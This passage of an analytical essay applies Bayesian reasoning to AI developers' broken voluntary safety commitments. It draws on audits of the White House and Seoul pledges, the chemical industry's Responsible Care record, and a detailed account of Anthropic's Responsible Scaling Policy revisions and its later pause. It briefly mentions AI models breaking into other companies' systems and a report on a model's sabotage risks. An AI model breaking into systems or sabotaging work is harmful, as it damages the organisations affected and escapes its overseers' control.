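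A simple model can produce the rates used so far. In this model, the gain from an early release is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 10, and a developer loses 5 if it is restricted. An opportunist that expects to be restricted after a breach will break its promise when the gain exceeds 5, which is half the time. A careful developer loses a further 4 by breaking its word, so it breaks its promise only when the gain exceeds 9, which is one time in ten. Under heavy pressure the possible gains are larger. If they are spread evenly from about 3.7 to 17, the rates are 0.6 for the careful developer and 0.9 for the opportunist.

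What a breach reveals about a developer depends on the response developers expect. If developers under ordinary conditions expected no restriction, opportunists would always break the promise and careful developers would break it 60% of the time, so a breach would lower the probability that the developer is careful only to 0.58. If they expected a restriction that cost them 6, careful developers would never break the promise and opportunists would break it 40% of the time, so a breach would certainly have come from an opportunist. At a cost of 10 or more, neither type would break the promise, and Bayes' rule would give no answer if one did. A regulator that toughens its policy therefore can't keep using breach rates from the lenient years.

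The careful developer's further loss of 4 comes partly from the value it places on the safeguard, and may also include a loss from breaking its word as such. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies a sender who wants to seem better than it is but loses more the bigger its lie. The loss could come from penalties when an audit finds misreporting, the effort of falsifying information, or a dislike of lying. A developer might similarly face an outside auditor, or staff who would resign if it broke its promise. Kartik models false reports rather than broken promises, but similar losses plausibly apply to both, and they could be one reason why breach rates differ between developers.

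Those costs don't necessarily depend on a developer's aims, though. An opportunist under close audit may keep its word more reliably than a careful developer that nobody checks. The costs may also not fully reveal a sender's type. In Kartik's main setting, the types never separate completely, however costly it is to lie. Almost every sender exaggerates, and the better ones eventually run out of stronger claims, so some of them make the same top claim. The receiver knows this and discounts what it hears.

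Separation can also be incomplete when an opportunist breaks its promises only some of the time. Suppose the gain from an early release is always 2 and the loss from restriction is still 5, while careful developers break one promise in ten because of accidents that no penalty would prevent. If the regulator restricted every developer that broke its promise, opportunists would never break theirs. Every breach would then come from a careful developer, and the regulator would have no reason to restrict anyone. But if the regulator restricted nobody, opportunists would always break their promises. A developer that broke its promise would then have a 0.19 probability of being careful, and the regulator would want to restrict every developer that did so.

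In equilibrium, both the opportunist and the regulator must randomize. The opportunist breaks its promise with probability about 0.16, so after a breach the regulator believes the developer is careful with probability 0.6. This is exactly its threshold, so it is indifferent about restricting the developer. It restricts 40% of the developers that break their promises, which makes the opportunist's expected loss 0.4 × 5 = 2. That equals the opportunist's gain, so it is indifferent as well. A breach therefore lowers the probability of "careful" only from 0.7 to 0.6. Strategies can also depend on a player's reputation. In a model from *Trust and Betrayals* (2020), one type randomizes between keeping and betraying trust while its reputation is low, and strictly prefers betrayal when its reputation is high.

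Expectations can make a promise worthless before anyone breaks it. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, model a firm that announces the quality it will supply and is either honest, meaning it always supplies what it announced, or opportunistic. If customers believe that a firm announcing high quality is opportunistic, they won't buy from it, so an honest firm has no reason to make the announcement and the belief is never tested. This can happen when the firm is always free to choose either quality, but it cannot persist if there is a small chance each period that only one quality is possible, for example because a contractor is ill. An honest firm then makes each announcement at least occasionally, and customers who doubted it learn something when it keeps its word.

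In the main version of this model, the honest firm announces only what it can do, so a firm that breaks one promise must be an opportunist. An AI developer commits to a safeguard months ahead, before it knows how hard the safeguard will be to build, so it is more realistic to assume that careful developers sometimes break commitments too.

### Errors in the update

The probability that a developer is careful after it breaks a commitment depends on the prior as well as on how often each type breaks such promises. If opportunists break them five times as often as careful developers, a prior of 0.7 that the developer is careful falls to 0.32, and a prior of 0.95 falls to 0.79, which is too high to justify restriction. An observer who ignores the prior may treat the 5 to 1 ratio as the odds against this developer and put the probability of "careful" at 0.17, which is correct only if the starting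 odds were even. A sign of this error is that the observer reaches the same verdict after the same breach on a developer with a long good record and on an unknown one.

Counting one event twice is an easier mistake to miss. If the regulator applies the ratio of 1 to 5 when it first reads about the breach and again when a second newspaper covers it, its belief falls to 0.09. That would be right for two separate breaches with independent causes. A second report of the same breach can only make the regulator surer that the breach happened. With the watchdog's error rates, one allegation gives 0.40, and two fully independent allegations about the same event give 0.32, the figure for a confirmed breach. A belief below 0.32 after any number of reports of one breach is a sign that the regulator has counted it more than once.

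Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found this error even when participants knew exactly how the reports were related. In their experiments, four computers each estimated an unknown number. One group saw all four estimates. Another saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one of the others. The second group could recover the four estimates with simple arithmetic, but many participants just averaged the numbers they saw, which gave the first computer too much weight. The error almost disappeared when there were only two numbers to combine, and most participants avoided it when the procedure drew their attention to the shared source. An observer of AI developers can apply this by tracing each story to its origin before updating, and counting five articles about one leaked memo as one report.

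A breach under heavy pressure is milder evidence against a developer than a breach under ordinary conditions. The posterior probability that the developer is careful is 0.61 after the first and 0.32 after the second. Some observers reach the opposite conclusion because they ask only how likely an opportunist would be to break the promise, and that probability is 0.9 under heavy pressure and 0.5 under ordinary conditions. They can explain in detail why an opportunist would have released the model early, but they have no estimate of what a careful developer would have done in the same position.

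## Estimating how often voluntary commitments are kept

The running example assumes that careful developers break such promises at a rate of 0.1 and opportunists at a rate of 0.5. A regulator facing a real breach would need better figures, and could look for them in audits of AI companies' pledges and in studies of industries with longer records. These sources give some idea of how often companies in general fall short, but they don't sort companies by their aims, so they don't provide the two separate rates needed for the update.

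### Three audits of AI developers

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The Midas Project (2025) graded companies on commitments from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those companies had promised to have policies in place by 10 February 2025 that set limits on the risks they would accept from their models. Seven outside experts graded safety practice in general, from model testing to whistleblower protection, for the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, publishes the index about twice a year.

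| Scorer | Basis of the scores | Companies | Range | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 indicators, using what companies had published by the end of 2024 | 16 | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI), mean 53% | No public evidence that the company did what the indicator describes |
| The Midas Project | Letter grades, mainly for the quality of the published policies | 16 | Six Fs, up to one B- (Anthropic) | Not publicly fulfilling every part of the commitment (ten companies) |
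| Future of Life Institute | 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 | 9 | 0.33 (Mistral, F) to 2.66 (Anthropic, C+), where an A is 4.0 | Weak safety practice, whatever the company had promised |

A company could score zero on a commitment in the White House audit and still have kept it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, none required companies to publish proof of what they had done. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), companies averaged 17% and eleven of the 16 scored zero, but a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in public.

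Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no such models and passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct suggested it was not keeping the commitment. Two of them independently scored every company and disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, in large part because the commitments were vague. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how to reduce this problem by turning each commitment, before the review starts, into specific procedures that a reviewer can check.

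For the Seoul commitments, the failure rate depends on what an observer counts. Ten of 16 companies, or 63%, fell short on at least one part by the deadline. By November 2025, eight of 20 signatories, or 40%, had published no safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The total had grown because more organisations signed up later, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records. Some cases are ambiguous. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, included a draft framework from xAI, which an observer could count as a kept promise, a missed deadline or a breach.

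The AI Safety Index is the least suitable of the three for measuring how often developers keep their promises. It gave an F to DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, and ranked Anthropic first even though reviewers criticised the company for retreating from a pledge. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

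Most of these changes look like revisions rather than breaches, which complicates counting breaches because a company that rewrites a promise before it comes due never breaks it. Suppose 100 developers promise to wait for a safeguard before releasing a model, 60 withdraw the promise before it comes due, and 8 of the other 40 release early. The breach rate is 8% among all the promises made but 20% among those still in force when they came due. The regulator in the running example needs the second figure, because its developer had not withdrawn the promise. A pause pledge that no model has triggered should not count as a kept promise, since nothing has tested it.

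The audits also provide little evidence on whether companies keep the kind of promise in the example. All 16 companies in the White House audit reported what their models could do, and doing so helps sell the models. Holding back a finished model costs money, and none of the 30 indicators measures whether a company did so.

### The chemical industry's longer record

The US chemical industry has a much longer record of voluntary commitments. In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, after public trust in the industry had fallen sharply, its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes. The association made the codes a condition of membership, but a board member described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members chose their own targets and assessed their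 own progress.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme's members cut toxic emissions faster than other chemical firms. They used the emissions reports that US factories must file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

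Members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for every lasting difference between firms, but that test uses only firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The evidence that membership did not speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after the programme started, so it may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the firms outside it.

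Even this study doesn't give a breach rate. The code on pollution called for ongoing reductions without specifying an amount, so a member could pollute more than its peers and still comply. Counting expulsions instead would give a breach rate of zero, because the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the codes.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, reviews the wider difficulties of such programmes. Poor performers may join to improve their image, members may sign up and then do little, and firms that stay out can still benefit from the industry's better reputation. The review relies heavily on Lenox's own work on Responsible Care, so it adds little independent support to the emissions study. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, also found collective-action problems in Responsible Care and argued for a different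 form of regulation.

Defenders of voluntary programmes can reply that the early version of Responsible Care was badly designed. Basta, writing in the trade press, praises the mandatory compliance and auditing that the programme added later, though new rules alone don't show that members changed their conduct. The US nuclear industry is a better comparison. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who credits the industry's self-regulatory body with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. That body twice gave its own assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

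King and Lenox accept much of this reply, since they too blame the lack of sanctions for Responsible Care's results. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference sanctions caused. Like the early Responsible Care programme, the White House commitments had no monitoring system. If sanctions matter, breach rates from those years may overestimate how often developers will break commitments that California's SB 53 now makes enforceable.

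### Who signs, and why

Companies that sign a pledge are rarely typical of their industry. In the chemical industry, larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were firms that polluted more than expected for their size and branch. King and Lenox suggest that dirtier firms had more to gain from membership because they were more likely to face lawsuits and campaigns, and after an accident a member could point to the programme as proof that it had taken care. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were, if they reported their emissions more fully. Nash finds the same motive among trade associations, which have imposed environmental codes only where the public or government distrusts the industry or thinks it unsafe.

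Better performers seem to have signed the White House commitments first. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% in the audit, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, many of those companies would have scored well without signing, and their scores don't show that the pledge changed their behaviour. The slow progress of Responsible Care's members doesn't show that their pledge was useless either, because they might have done even worse without it.

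To update on a breach, a regulator needs to know only how often each type of developer breaks such a promise, for whatever reason. It doesn't need to know what effect pledges have, as it would if it were deciding whether to ask companies for more of them.

But selection can still bias the estimate if the average comes from a different group of signatories. Suppose careful signatories break 10% of their promises and opportunists break 50%. A group in which 30% of companies are opportunists then breaks 22% of its promises. A pledge that attracts companies hoping to deflect criticism might have 60% opportunists, and that group would break 34%, even though each type breaks promises at the same rate as before.

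### From a compliance score to a breach rate for each type

The first step is to correct the score for the auditor's errors. Let *s* be the share of promises that the auditor marks as kept and *k* the share that companies really kept. The auditor finds evidence for a share *d* of the kept promises, and wrongly gives credit for a share *f* of the broken ones. Then

*s* = *k* × *d* + (1 − *k*) × *f*, so *k* = (*s* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*).

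If each indicator counts as one promise and the auditor made no errors, the White House average of 53% means that companies broke 47% of their promises. If the auditor found evidence for only 70% of the kept promises and never credited a broken one, companies broke 24%. If it found every kept promise but also credited a fifth of the broken ones, companies broke 59%. These error rates are guesses, since nobody has measured the real ones, but even these moderate rates make the estimated breach rate vary by a factor of more than two.

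The second step is to divide the average between the two types, and the average alone can't do this. If careful developers break the promise at a rate *x* and opportunists at a rate *y*, the average for the running example is

*b* = 0.7*x* + 0.3*y*.

This is one equation with two unknowns. The original rates of 0.1 and 0.5 give an average of 0.22, but so do rates of 0.2 and about 0.27. A breach lowers the probability that the developer is careful to 0.32 with the first pair of rates, but only to 0.64 with the second.

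The next table uses the same prior of 0.7 and shows two ways to divide a low average and two ways to divide a high one.

| Average breach rate | Rate for careful developers | Rate for opportunists | Probability of "careful" after a breach | After a kept promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

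In every row except the last, the regulator would restrict the developer after a breach. The regulator's belief differs greatly between the first two rows, although an audit would find the same breach rate in both.

A high average does limit how far a breach can lower the probability that a developer is careful. If half of all developers break a promise and only 30% are opportunists, careful developers must account for at least 20 of every 50 breaches. The probability that a developer is careful after a breach is then at least 0.40, and at most 0.70 if careful developers don't break promises more often than opportunists do. With an average of 10%, opportunists could have committed every breach, so the range is 0 to 0.70. The corrected White House figures give a range of 0 to 0.70 if companies broke 24% of their promises, and 0.49 to 0.70 if they broke 59%. If the average reached 75%, a breach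 could not lower the regulator's probability below its threshold of 0.6.

Data from two groups with different mixes of types would supply the missing equation. Suppose the regulator knows that 90% of one group and 50% of another are careful, and that the groups break 14% and 30% of their promises. Both figures fit only if careful developers break promises at a rate of 0.1 and the others at a rate of 0.5. The method assumes that each type breaks promises at the same rate in both groups, and its results depend heavily on the assumed mix. If 70% of the second group were careful, the rates would be 0.06 and 0.86, and a breach would lower the probability of "careful" to 0.14 instead of 0.32.

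This method can give an impossible result when applied to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers. Its six members averaged 74% in the White House audit, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. If 90% of the members and 50% of the others were careful, opportunists would have to miss more than 100% of the indicators. So either those shares are wrong or the groups differ in more than their aims. The second is very likely, because Forum members are mostly large developers that publish more about their models, and the Forum issues technical reports partly to help companies comply.

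The regulator can often decide without knowing either rate exactly. If *x* is careful developers' breach rate and *b* is the average rate, the probability that a developer is careful, given a breach, is 0.7 × *x*/*b*. This is below 0.6 whenever *x* is less than about 86% of *b*. If companies break 47% of such promises, the regulator should restrict the developer unless it thinks careful developers break more than about 40% of them.

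## Weighing the reasons a developer gives

A developer that breaks a promise usually explains why. In the running example, the regulator's probability that the developer is careful fell from 0.7 to 0.32 after the early release. Suppose the developer then says that the old model had a dangerous flaw, and that keeping it in use until the safeguard was ready would have been riskier than releasing the new one. If that is true, a careful developer might well have released early too, but an opportunist could give the same explanation.

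### When an explanation is evidence

The regulator needs to know how likely each type would be to give this explanation after a breach. Let *t* be the probability that the explanation is true, which can differ between the types. Let *a* be the probability that a developer gives the explanation when it is true, and *b* the probability that it gives the explanation when it is false. A developer of either type then gives it with probability

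*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b* = *b* + *t* × (*a* − *b*).

If *a* equals *b*, the last term is zero, both types give the explanation equally often, and the likelihood ratio is 1. An explanation is therefore evidence only if developers are less likely to give it when it is false. It must also be true of careful developers more often than of opportunists, because if both types are equally likely to have the reason, the explanation favours neither.

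Suppose the explanation is true for 80% of the careful developers that broke the promise and 20% of the opportunists that did. Suppose also that developers give the explanation 90% of the time when it is true. The regulator's belief then depends on how often developers would give it when it is false.

| Chance of making the claim when it is false | Careful developers that make it | Opportunists that make it | Probability of "careful" after the claim |
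|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The regulator's threshold is 0.6, so the claim changes its decision only if developers would make it falsely less than about 6% of the time. When false claims are rare, not making the claim is also evidence. If developers would make it falsely 10% of the time, there is only a 0.14 probability that a developer that didn't make it is careful.

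### Four questions about an explanation

Nobody can measure *b* directly, but a regulator can look for things that would make a false explanation harder or more expensive to give.

One consideration is whether the developer wrote the exception before it needed it. Suppose there are ten respectable reasons for releasing a model early, and each has an independent 10% chance of being true in a given case. A developer that looks for a reason after the release will find at least one true one in 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, of cases. An opportunistic developer can therefore often give a true reason that had nothing to do with its decision. If the original promise had named only one of these reasons as an exception, the developer could have truthfully used it in only 10% of cases.

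Whether outsiders can check the stated cause also matters. A flaw in an old model leaves dated test results and bug reports, so a developer that invents one risks exposure. A claim about what rivals would have done is much safer to make because it is hard to check. Explanations that reveal faults outsiders would have missed deserve some extra credit. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public history of its safety policy. In an October 2024 entry, it admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. An opportunist would have had little reason to disclose this. The lapses were small, though, and in the same update Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

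The regulator can then ask when the developer announced the change. A developer that gives up a promise long before it would restrict what the developer does gives others time to respond. It also accepts criticism earlier than it has to, before it knows how much it will gain.

A developer that withdraws one promise often offers others in its place. Like schooling in Spence's model, the new promises are informative only if they are harder for one type of developer than for the other. For example, giving an outside auditor the right to publish its findings is harder for a developer with something to hide.

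### Escape clauses with a price

Making promises with no exceptions can be a mistake, even for a serious developer. Lohmann (1992) showed why in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. A government wants the public to believe it will keep inflation low, but also wants to be able to respond to a severe economic shock. In Lohmann's model, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. It keeps the power to overrule the banker, but faces a penalty for doing so.

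When shocks are small, overruling the banker would hurt the government more than it would help, so the banker sets policy freely and inflation stays low. When a shock is large, the government would be willing to overrule the banker. The banker foresees this and gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The government does better under this arrangement than with a rigid rule, no commitment, or a banker it can never overrule. The arrangement works best when overruling the banker does the government some harm, but not so much that it would never be willing to do it.

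A similar calculation applies to the promise to wait. Suppose that 90% of the time conditions are ordinary, and the developer gains 2 from an early release while the public loses 3. In the other 10% there is an emergency, such as the dangerous flaw in the old model. The developer then gains 8 from an early release, and the public loses 10 if the developer waits. Under a rigid promise the developer waits even in emergencies, so the public loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average. With no promise the developer always releases early, and the public loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average. If the developer can escape its promise by paying 5, it does so only in emergencies. The public then loses nothing from the timing of releases, and even if the payment is entirely wasted, the average loss is only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

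With any penalty between 2 and 8, the developer would use the clause only in an emergency. Below 2 it would use the clause all the time, and above 8 it would never use it. A penalty within that range also means the regulator doesn't have to verify the emergency, because a developer in ordinary conditions wouldn't accept the penalty. Instead of a fine, the penalty could be a public admission that the developer's own model is dangerous, provided the admission would really hurt the developer.

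### How people react to broken promises and excuses

Experiments on political threats and on trust suggest that people take reasons into account, though not always in the way the likelihoods require.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, presented more than 1,000 US adults with a crisis in which one country invades another. The president either stays out or threatens to use force and then does nothing. The invasion succeeds in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. People evidently object to the inconsistency itself, not only to the outcome.

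In a survey experiment for *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, also with US adults, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) told some respondents that the president had backed down because of new information. This justification substantially reduced disapproval, while the president's party made little difference. Respondents could not check the new information, so by the likelihood test they should have given credit for it only if they thought a president without new information would have been less likely to claim it.

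How a developer should respond to a failure seems to depend on whether the failure was one of competence or integrity. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a videotaped job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, and in others of breaking them on purpose. An apology restored more trust when the accusation concerned competence, and a denial restored more when it concerned integrity. This is probably because an apology admits guilt, which does more damage in matters of integrity, as Reeder and Brewer's model would predict. But if evidence of guilt emerged later, an accountant who had apologised was trusted more than one who had denied the accusation.

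This gives a guilty developer a motive to deny bad intent or to present a failure of integrity as one of competence. A regulator that reacted as the participants did would reward the developer for doing so, at least until the evidence arrived.

In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had laboratory participants decide over several rounds whether to pass money to a partner. Any money they passed grew, and the partner could return a share or keep everything. After the partner had kept everything in early rounds, a run of fair returns could restore trust, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. If the partner had also deceived participants about what it would do, a later promise helped less, and trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of fair returns.

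The direction of these results probably applies to regulators better than their size does. Regulators can demand documents, take months to decide and consult people who know the industry, while survey respondents and students in a laboratory can't. The experiments also measured approval or trust, whereas a regulator has to compare two kinds of loss. But training doesn't remove every bias, as the admissions staff who neglected grading standards showed, and regulators answer to a public that resembles the survey samples. None of the experiments establishes how much trust the wrongdoer deserved, so they predict reactions without showing which ones are justified.

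### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The best-documented case of a developer explaining a withdrawn promise is Anthropic's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would need to have a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

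Every version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) left the company some way to avoid its commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the escape clause widened between the first version and the second. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) then replaced the whole arrangement.

| Version | Promise about pausing | When Anthropic could go ahead anyway |
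|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
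| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if it lags behind competitors that all have strong safety measures | All other situations |

The clause in version 2, which Anthropic never used, carried the kind of burden that Lohmann's model requires. A company using it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate.

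Besides dropping the general promise to pause, version 3.0 turned the protection of model weights against theft by powerful states into a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Version 3.0 also dropped the requirement to make an "affirmative case" that Anthropic had mitigated the risks of a model able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

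Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also kept its internal channels for reporting violations and a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. It added Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover some models used only inside the company, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it calls "not hard commitments". If it goes ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Outside reviewers must examine a report only if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. A model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

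### How well Anthropic's reasons hold up

Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later thresholds on its own. In the policy, Anthropic added that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

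Anthropic had included an exception about competitors in version 2, but it didn't rely on it. The exception applied when another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic was considering only what might happen later. In version 3.0, it described a responsible developer pausing while others raced ahead as a situation that "has not yet arisen". Anthropic's new reason is less surprising because it had raised the same worry in 2024, but the exception doesn't cover what it did.

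Some of the reasons are easy to check. The security standard that Anthropic mentioned comes from a RAND report, which describes the highest level as "currently not possible", and anyone can see how little the federal government had legislated. But no document could settle the central claim, that the world would be less safe if Anthropic paused alone. An opportunist with a valuable product would find that claim just as convenient as a careful developer would. In the notation above, *b* is high for this claim, so by itself it should change an observer's beliefs very little.

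The timing is more favourable to Anthropic, with some qualifications. No model had triggered a pause, so Anthropic revised its commitment without breaching it. But two weeks earlier, when Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for entry-level AI research, it had said that ruling this out was becoming harder. The revision removed that threshold, though Anthropic did not escape all scrutiny, because it had by then published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. An employee, Drake Thomas, later said that staff had discussed something like the revised policy since January 2025, but outsiders had no comparable time to object because it took effect on the day it was announced.

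The replacement promises required only modest sacrifices from Anthropic at first. Risk Reports take work and may contain embarrassing findings, but Anthropic writes them and decides what to remove. The promise to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead could require a very large sacrifice, but it applies only to highly capable models and only while Anthropic believes nobody else will soon have one.

### Critics, a defence and a mixed verdict

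Critics mainly complain that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanked the company for announcing the change in advance, but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on and had made future agreements harder. The post quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. It also quotes an old exchange in which an employee, Evan Hubinger, rebuked someone for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

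Most of these critics did not want Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought a company should answer for breaking a promise even when breaking it is the best choice. Thomas, who preferred the new policy, agreed that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

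Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He argues that nobody knows enough about the future of AI to write rigid promises that will still make sense years later. He says the old policy worked well when its goals were difficult but achievable, as with the filters against weapons-related requests, but that when the goals were out of reach, it gave staff little to work towards and pressured them to conclude that models were still below the thresholds. He wants people to judge a revision by whether the new policy is better, without presuming that loosening a promise is wrong.

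Karnofsky's point about pressure is persuasive, and the pressure is a real drawback of rigid commitments. It also gives observers a reason to re-examine the judgements Anthropic made while the old policy was in force, although Karnofsky doesn't believe any of them were unreasonable. His wider argument leaves out that a promise is useful to others because they can plan around it, which they can't do if the developer will drop it whenever something else seems better. The benefits of the new policy don't compensate someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the old one.

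Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI but wrote in a personal capacity, started with a negative view and became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they noted that the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They compare the company's three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the last, partly because using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little risk even when that was false.

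They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and a Risk Report that admits high risk while defending a release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, which would have cost little and been easy to check. Their verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how its competitors respond.

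### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it remained free to pause in circumstances the policy doesn't cover. It later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause in such cases. This is a statement of attitude, so it would be very hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

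Two of the other changes deserve more attention. Version 3.0 had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have ordinary security clearance, and version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's reason, that a growing company has to restrict its most sensitive information, is plausible, but it had weakened one of the replacement promises within five months. It also twice redefined the threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to match the "highly capable" standard that triggers the promises to delay. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross this threshold by speeding up research if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic says the threshold has proved difficult to define, which may well be true, but a developer that can redefine the trigger has much control over whether its promise ever applies.

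Anthropic's record on the Roadmap was better. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a goal of finding weaknesses in the company's filters at least as well as all participants in its public bug-hunting programme combined. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027, and reported success in October 2026. The company did the comparison itself, so an outside check would make the result more convincing.

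Then, in November, Anthropic held models back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on developers' choices, including whether they are willing to hold back a model when something looks wrong. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he used the essay to announce that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models, had moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and was using the time to transfer technical staff to safety and security work. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* adds that the delay could grow if Anthropic was not satisfied by January, and that no incident had prompted it.

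Amodei described the delays as costly, and they came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. They are better evidence about Anthropic's aims than anything it wrote in February, because an opportunist would have been less willing to bear the cost. However, AI models had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and several leading developers had signed a safety accord with President Trump. An opportunist might also have slowed down in those conditions to protect its reputation or avoid stricter rules. In April, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's response to Amodei's essay, still concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

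### Why informed observers disagreed

People who had read the same documents had very different opinions of Anthropic after the February revision. Much of the difference could come from how they had understood the promise beforehand. The following numbers illustrate this and are not estimates for Anthropic.

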